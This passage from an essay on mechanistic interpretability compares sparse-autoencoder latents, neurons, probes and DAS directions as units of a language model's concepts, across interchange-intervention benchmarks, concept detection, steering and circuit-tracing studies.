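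Grindrod also suggests that an SAE's flat list, in which each latent has its own label, resembles atomism. The absorption experiments can test this. If latents were atoms, what one responds to should not depend on which others are in the list. But the latent for women's names responds to "Lily" only if "Lily" has no latent of its own. In a TopK SAE, latents still depend on each other after training, because a latent is active only if it is among the k strongest. Learned latents therefore fit atomism badly. This isn't yet evidence for holism about the model, since the competition between latents takes place in the SAE.

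Grindrod acknowledges that the holistic alternative also has a difficulty. A network needs separate nodes, but there is always another direction between any two. Grindrod answers that nothing meaningful should lie halfway between the latent for Helen Keller and the latent for Jane Goodall, so meanings are mostly discrete even if the space isn't. That seems right for people, and the experiments on days of the week also support it. But it fails for the count of characters in a line, where a latent for 40 to 60 characters would make as much sense as its neighbours for 35 to 55 and 45 to 65.

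The dependence on seeds is a more serious problem for the network. Words don't change when someone trains another SAE, but if latents are nodes as well, two researchers who train SAEs with different seeds on the same layer of the same model will draw different networks. Grindrod's own standard, which compares nearest neighbours, suggests a way to test whether the difference matters. One could check whether the words and stable latents that two runs share have the same neighbours in both. If they do, the relations would be a property of the model, even though many of the remaining nodes are not.

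## The candidates compared on the same tasks

A list of latents that changes with the random seed might still be the best available description of a model if the alternatives do worse. To test this, researchers have compared several kinds of unit on the same tasks, which include finding a variable that the model computes with, detecting a concept in text, steering the model towards a concept, and tracing how the model reaches an answer.

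A poor score on one of these tasks can mean that the model's concepts are missing from the list, but even a complete list could score poorly if the task suits another method better.

### Exchanging one variable between two prompts

The best-controlled comparisons use *interchange interventions*. The researcher runs a model on two prompts, copies part of an internal vector from one run into the other, and checks whether the output changes as it should if that part holds a particular variable.

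Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, illustrate this with addition. To add 17 and 25 on paper, one adds 7 and 5, writes 2, carries 1, and gets 42. In 30 + 47 there is nothing to carry. Suppose a researcher suspects that a model also carries, and that it stores the carry along a certain direction at a certain layer. The test has three steps:

1. Run the model on "30+47=" and record how far the vector extends along that direction.
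2. Run it on "17+25=" and replace the vector's extent along the direction with the recorded value.
3. Let the remaining layers finish and read the answer.

If the direction holds only the carry, the model should answer 32. An answer of 42 would mean that the exchange had no effect, and an answer of 77 would mean that it had copied the whole problem. The score is the share of prompt pairs on which the model gives the predicted answer. The test inserts only values that the model produces for some prompt, unlike steering at ten times a latent's maximum.

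The "part of a vector" can be some of its coordinates, some latents of an SAE, or its extent along any direction, so one test can compare all of them. A two-dimensional example shows why the choice matters. Suppose a model stores variable A along (0.6, 0.8) and variable B along (−0.8, 0.6), which are perpendicular. The first prompt has A = 1 and B = 0, giving the vector (0.6, 0.8), and the second has A = 0 and B = 1, giving (−0.8, 0.6). Replacing the first vector's extent along A's direction with the second's sets A to 0 and leaves B at 0. Replacing its dimension 1 instead gives (−0.8, 0.8), which has A = 0.16 and B = 1.12, so both variables change.

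### Cities and their attributes

An early comparison of this kind, *RAVEL* by Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), used Llama-2-7b and facts about cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, objects and occupations. As the model completes "Paris is in the continent of", the researchers replace the part of its vector for Paris that supposedly encodes the continent with the same part of its vector for Tokyo. The answer should change from Europe to Asia, but after the same replacement the model should still complete "People in Paris speak" with French, not Japanese. The benchmark averages the success rates on these two requirements, so copying the whole vector scores badly because it changes every attribute.

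The table below gives separate percentage scores for entities and prompts not used in training. Principal components are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the vectors vary along them. *Distributed alignment search* (DAS) searches all directions for those that make the exchanges succeed.

| What the researchers exchanged | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Whole vector | 40.5 | 39.5 |
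| Principal components | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| SAE latents | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Directions from a probe | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Dimensions | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| Directions from DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| DAS, also trained to leave other attributes alone | 60.1 | 65.6 |

This comparison was biased against the latents. Huang and colleagues chose the dimensions by training on exchanges like those in the test, but chose the latents with a classifier that only predicted the attribute. The model may not use a latent that predicts the attribute. The SAE also reconstructs vectors imperfectly, which can worsen the model's answer even if the right latents were exchanged. Neither dimensions nor perpendicular directions have this problem.

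Every supervised method had trouble separating some pairs of attributes, such as latitude and longitude. Similarly, an exchange that changed a city's country tended to change its language too. Since several different methods had trouble with the same pairs, the results suggest that the model itself links these attributes. If so, "country" and "language" may not be separate units for Llama-2-7b, even though they are separate concepts for people.

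### The same selection for every unit

Mueller and colleagues removed the difference in selection by training a *mask* for dimensions, principal components and SAE latents alike. A mask is a list of on-off switches that determines which entries to exchange, and they trained it to make the exchanges succeed. DAS again learned its own directions. They concluded that SAE latents are no better than "neurons", their term for any dimension of an internal vector.

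Two of their tasks are multiple-choice questions. They propose that the model first finds the position of the right answer among the four options and then looks up the letter at that position. To tell these two variables apart, the experiment uses a second prompt with different letters and the right answer in a different position. If the exchange transfers the position, the model should give the letter that appears in the first prompt at the second prompt's right position. If it transfers the answer letter, the model should give the second prompt's right letter.

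The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B, with SAEs from the public Llama Scope collection. The multiple-choice results are for easy school science questions. Each number is the percentage of successful exchanges, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

| | Answer letter | Answer position | Carry in addition | Continent of a city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS directions | 88 (99) | 74 (84) | 54 (65) | 75 (83) |
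| Dimensions | 85 (100) | 69 (82) | 47 (58) | 68 (80) |
| Principal components | 84 (100) | 72 (83) | 37 (56) | 62 (74) |
| SAE latents | 74 (94) | 55 (67) | 38 (55) | 64 (72) |
| Whole vector | 68 (100) | 47 (72) | 35 (45) | 53 (62) |

Including a simpler multiple-choice task and the results for Gemma-2-2B, these tasks give 16 comparisons between dimensions and SAE latents. Averaged over layers, dimensions did better in all 16, though sometimes by only a point or two. SAE latents did slightly better than principal components on all six comparisons of city attributes, so they were not always the weakest choice after the whole vector, although the paper's discussion suggests they were.

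DAS usually did best, as expected. Any set of dimensions is also a set of directions, so DAS can select everything that a mask on dimensions can, and much more. Mueller and colleagues treat its score as a target for methods that don't know the variable in advance. DAS finds directions for "answer position" only after a person has proposed that variable and built pairs of prompts that vary it, so it doesn't provide a rival inventory of concepts that could include variables nobody had thought of.

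### Why sets of dimensions do well

A mask can exchange hundreds of dimensions at once, and a set that large can separate two concepts even if neither has anything to do with the model's own axes. The good results for dimensions therefore may not be evidence in favour of those axes.

Suppose two concepts, A and B, have unrelated random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions. Each direction has a coordinate on every dimension, some large and some small. If we exchange only the dimensions on which A's coordinate is larger in size than B's, which is about half of them, each concept's reading changes by a share of the full change equal to the sum of its squared coordinates on those dimensions. This share is 1/2 + 1/π, or about 82%, for A and 1/2 − 1/π, or about 18%, for B. The difference will often be enough to change the answer about A without changing the answer about B.

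The test would have to include randomly rotated axes to show that the model's own dimensions are special, but none of the five baselines uses them. The sign-pattern experiments by Nalagatla and colleagues also lack this control. Dimensions usually beat principal components, which are a kind of rotation. But these are not typical rotated axes, because they pack as much of the variation as possible into the first few.

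### What the latents lacked

The result for answer position is stronger evidence against SAE latents as an inventory. DAS shows that at some layers Llama-3.1-8B has directions that behave much as the position of the right answer should, with 84% of exchanges succeeding. The mask could combine any number of latents from the whole list, yet it reached only 67% at the best layer, less than the 72% from copying the whole vector. Gemma-2-2B shows a similar gap on the simpler questions, with 93% for DAS and 65% for latents.

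The latents did better on the answer letter, which is a token that the model is about to write. An SAE trained on ordinary text may see too few multiple-choice questions to learn a latent for "the right answer is in third place", which would fit Templeton and colleagues' finding that rare concepts often lack a latent. Reconstruction errors probably contribute too. Under either explanation, the SAE's list of concepts is still incomplete, but the latents it did learn could still be real units.

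Low scores for every method may also mean that the model doesn't have the proposed variable. For the carry, all the methods scored at chance on Gemma-2-2B and only somewhat better on Llama-3.1-8B. Mueller and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from the tokenizers, since Llama's keeps a two-digit number as one token and Gemma's splits it into digits. Perhaps neither model carries the way people do. This kind of benchmark compares units fairly only for variables that the model has, and researchers have to guess which those are.

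Directions may not be the best units for all of these variables either. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the model could represent the carry nonlinearly. In a later competition on the same benchmark, described in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), methods that could transform the vectors nonlinearly located variables substantially better. But a more flexible method can also construct a variable that the model represents only in pieces, so a higher score doesn't prove that the model has a single nonlinear unit for that variable.

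### Detecting a concept

For detection, the obvious alternative to a latent is a linear probe. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared the two in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, using 113 datasets and mostly Gemma-2-9B. The tasks ranged from recognising basketball players to judging whether one sentence follows from another. For each dataset, they found the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between positive and negative examples, then trained a classifier on those latents alone. They compared this with five standard classifiers that used the model's vector directly.

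They reasoned that latents should help most when labels are scarce or unreliable. A probe trained on only a few examples can easily fit a coincidence in the data, and a list of ready-made concepts gives it fewer coincidences to fit. They therefore varied the number of training examples from 2 to 1,024, made one class rare, and mislabeled up to half of the examples.

The researchers measured how much adding SAE classifiers to the methods already available improved results. For each dataset, they picked the method that did best on validation data and recorded its AUC on separate test data. Under normal conditions, they picked an SAE classifier for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average AUC fell slightly. SAE classifiers brought no meaningful gain with scarce data or rare classes either. Validation data can't be trusted when labels are wrong, so for that condition the researchers compared one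 SAE classifier directly with a linear probe, and again found no advantage.

Kantamneni and colleagues partly reproduced a small advantage for latents that an earlier Anthropic report had found. The report used each latent's highest activation anywhere in a text instead of its activation at the last token. With this method, latents beat the alternatives on 19.6% of 60 of the datasets, up from 2.2%. But the alternatives still used only the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues added a probe that could also draw on the whole text, the share fell to 8.7%.

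The Anthropic report had compared latents with the maximum value of each dimension over the text, and Kantamneni and colleagues found that these dimension maximums work badly. This is a small but direct comparison of the two units. A latent is zero on most tokens, so its maximum shows whether its concept occurred anywhere in the text. A dimension has some value on every token, so its maximum is harder to interpret.

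Google DeepMind's interpretability team got a similar result on a practical problem. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether SAE latents could detect harmful intent in users' prompts when the test prompts differed in kind from the training prompts. Linear probes did better than the latents, and partly for this reason the team reduced its work on SAEs.

### Does losing to a probe matter?

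Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected in a discussion of the DeepMind report that even SAEs with perfect latents and nothing missing might not beat ordinary probes. He argued that the experiments test whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, and that this could be false even if the list of concepts were perfect. Kantamneni and colleagues concede a similar point about their own results.

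One of the report's authors answered that a narrow loss would have been acceptable, but that a clear gap suggests the SAE had not found the right concepts. Either the model has no concept of "harmful intent", or the SAE missed it. The author also stressed that other failed applications and known faults of SAEs had contributed to the team's decision.

I think Marks is mostly right about the inference. Researchers train a probe on labels that define the concept as they understand it. Another participant in the discussion imagined a model whose concept is slightly different but agrees with the human labels on nearly every example. Matching the model's concept perfectly would then make a latent score worse than a probe trained on the human labels. To avoid this, the participant proposed predicting what the model will do, such as whether it will refuse a request, instead of what people call harmful.

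The individual latents are more informative about the inventory than the averages. One task was to recognise sentences containing the phrase "living room". A single latent, labelled as mentions of living rooms, did this with an AUC of 0.99. When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the sentences into French, its AUC fell to 0.64. They then tried the phrase in 15 other languages, and the latent responded less to all of them than to English and not at all to French. Unlike the latent for the Golden Gate Bridge, this one is closer to an English phrase than to a concept. Another latent might respond to the French phrase, but the inventory would then contain two entries for the same concept.

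Another latent responded to ungrammatical sentences, but its AUC on a standard test of grammar was only 0.76. Many of its apparent errors were mistakes in the dataset's labels. Three language models judged 1,000 of the sentences, and their majority verdict differed from the official labels on 25%. On those sentences, the latent matched the majority more often than a probe trained on the official labels did. The probe had learned mistakes from the labels, which were not used to train the SAE. A latent can therefore score low because it is right where the labels are wrong, though the researchers later found that an ordinary probe could also expose many of the mislabelled sentences.

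Discovering a new pattern is a different task from detecting a known one. In a dataset of human and machine-written text, one of the most useful SAE latents responded mainly to punctuation, which led Kantamneni and colleagues to notice that the machine-written texts more often ended in a full stop. They could also have found this with a probe, by running it on other text and looking at what activated it. But someone had to collect labelled texts before training the probe, while the latents already existed and suggested an explanation nobody had been looking for. Marks and his opponents largely agreed that SAEs are useful for suggesting such hypotheses. They saw SAEs as more like methods for clustering data than a procedure for finding the model's true directions.

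SAEs with lower reconstruction error have not clearly improved the detection results. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, ending with the Matryoshka SAE, and found a slight upward trend in detection performance that was not statistically significant. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post on the same experiments, suggests that reconstruction error may be a poor guide to how useful an SAE is.

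### Steering towards a concept

Steering comparisons test how well a method makes the model bring a given concept into its answers. *AxBench* (Wu et al., 2025) introduced a benchmark for this and found that even simple alternatives steered better than SAEs.

The result depends on how one picks the latent. Someone who wants the model to write about trains will normally look for a latent labelled "trains", but a latent that responds to trains doesn't necessarily make the model write about them. Similarly, some of the most active latents in Templeton and colleagues' experiment had little effect on the answer.

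Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, offer what they call a partial rebuttal. When they used labelled data to select and relabel latents, the SAEs came close to the benchmark's reference result for LoRA, which trains a small addition to the model's weights. They attribute most of the earlier gap to choosing the wrong latents or giving them the wrong labels. They also found that SAEs with more active latents could steer well, so extreme sparsity may not be necessary.

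Supervision improves the tool but makes the result less relevant to the inventory, because if we need labelled examples to find the right entry, we can't locate a concept from the list alone. The list could still contain the right directions.

*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that the latents that steer well tended to point in nearly the same direction as a probe trained for the concept. However, the usual selection method gave low ranks to some latents close to the probe's direction, because the SAE had split the concept into several similar latents and only some of them were strongly active. The paper proposes steering with these neighbouring latents together, which treats the group as the unit, at least for steering. The probe's direction is a fair summary of the group.

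LoRA changes how the model computes without identifying anything in it as the concept, so a latent's loss to LoRA is no evidence against latents as units. A loss to a single direction learned from examples would be more relevant, but it would show only that the latent's direction isn't the best one for producing the concept. The directions that best detect the concept may be different.

### Tracing a computation with neurons

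The comparisons so far favour supervised directions or find little difference between the other units. None of them included neurons in the strict sense of units inside an MLP block. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares these neurons with SAE latents in circuits.

The task was to choose the right verb form, for example "does" and not "do" after "The athlete that the managers like". The researchers ranked the units of Llama-3.1-8B by their estimated influence on the difference between the two forms' scores. They kept the highest-ranked units, replaced all the others with their average values, and measured how much of the difference remained:

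faithfulness = (difference with the circuit − difference with no units) / (difference with the full model − difference with no units)

If the difference is 4 for the full model, 0 with every unit set to its average, and 3.6 for the circuit alone, the faithfulness is 0.9. The researchers also did the reverse and replaced only the circuit's units with their averages. If the circuit is complete, this leaves no difference, because the units outside it can't produce one. With a better type of unit, a circuit should need fewer of them to pass both tests.

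Earlier studies concluded that latents give much smaller circuits than neurons. According to Arora and colleagues, those studies used the MLP block's *output*, whose coordinates are not neurons because the vector has the same axes as the residual stream. When Arora and colleagues used the actual neurons, the circuits were about 100 times smaller than those built from MLP outputs.

This is the clearest measured difference between neurons and dimensions. All the information in the output is already in the neurons' activations, so the gap probably comes from the choice of axes, as the rotation argument predicts.

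Latents still had a small lead over neurons, but it disappeared when the researchers changed how they estimated influence. The first method averages a unit's effect over ten steps between two values. The second, called RelP, holds the nonlinear parts of the model at their values for the prompt and calculates the effect in one pass. With RelP, about 200 neurons scored nearly perfectly on both tests, matching the SAE latents for MLP blocks. The ranking of neurons and latents therefore depended partly on the search method.

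Performing as well as SAE features is a good result for neurons, because neurons are already part of the model. The set of neurons doesn't depend on a random seed, and using them leaves no reconstruction error. With SAEs, the researchers had to allow circuits to include the error as an extra unit without a meaning.

### What the neurons in a circuit mean

The neurons in a small circuit need not correspond to a small set of concepts. Lindsey and colleagues had used transcoder latents to trace the steps from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "Austin". Arora and colleagues repeated the study with the neurons of the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and found 257 neurons for this question. They picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions, which a language model had written, and sorted them into six groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the strength of a group changed the model's top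 answer for five of the six. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, for example, the model named capitals of other states.

One neuron in layer 23, described as responding to the word "is" in statements about state capitals, had a large effect by itself. Varying its strength could make the model answer with the state instead of the capital on most of 50 questions about state capitals.

The other descriptions fit less well. The "Dallas" group consists of a neuron that responds mainly to Houston and another that responds to various places in Texas. A neuron in the "say Austin" group promotes words that end in "un". These neurons evidently help to produce the answer, but none of them specifically represents Dallas or Austin. The groups have the meanings one would want in an inventory of concepts, but the researchers made them by hand and left out 234 neurons that also had enough influence to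 pass the threshold.

The verb task is also limited because all its sentences follow a few patterns and differ mainly in whether the subject is singular or plural. A neuron that responds to plural subjects, Korean text and citations would look like a plural neuron here, because the task contains no Korean or citations. A circuit can therefore be compact on one task even if its neurons have many unrelated roles elsewhere. Arora and colleagues have good evidence that neurons are efficient units for tracing a particular computation, which was their aim, but this doesn't show that each neuron represents one concept.

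### The missing comparison

None of these benchmarks included tokens as names for internal directions. The J-lens is too recent for the 2025 comparisons, and there seems to be no published test comparing J-lens vectors with SAE latents on tasks like these. Gurnee and colleagues compared the two only on how strongly MLP blocks amplify them. Other researchers have used the J-lens to describe directions found by other methods. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026), for instance, approximates a direction as a sum of a few J-lens vectors and lists the tokens that score highest and lowest along it. This gives the direction a readable description but doesn't test whether SAE latents would describe it better.

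The multiple-choice task would be a good place to start. A researcher could break each vector into a short sum of J-lens vectors plus a remainder, and train the same kind of mask to choose which J-lens vectors to exchange. The answer letter is a token the model is about to write, so J-lens vectors should do well on it almost by definition. It is harder to predict how well they would do on the position of the right answer, because the model might represent position along the directions for words like "third", or in a form that doesn't correspond to any token, as it does with the length of a line.
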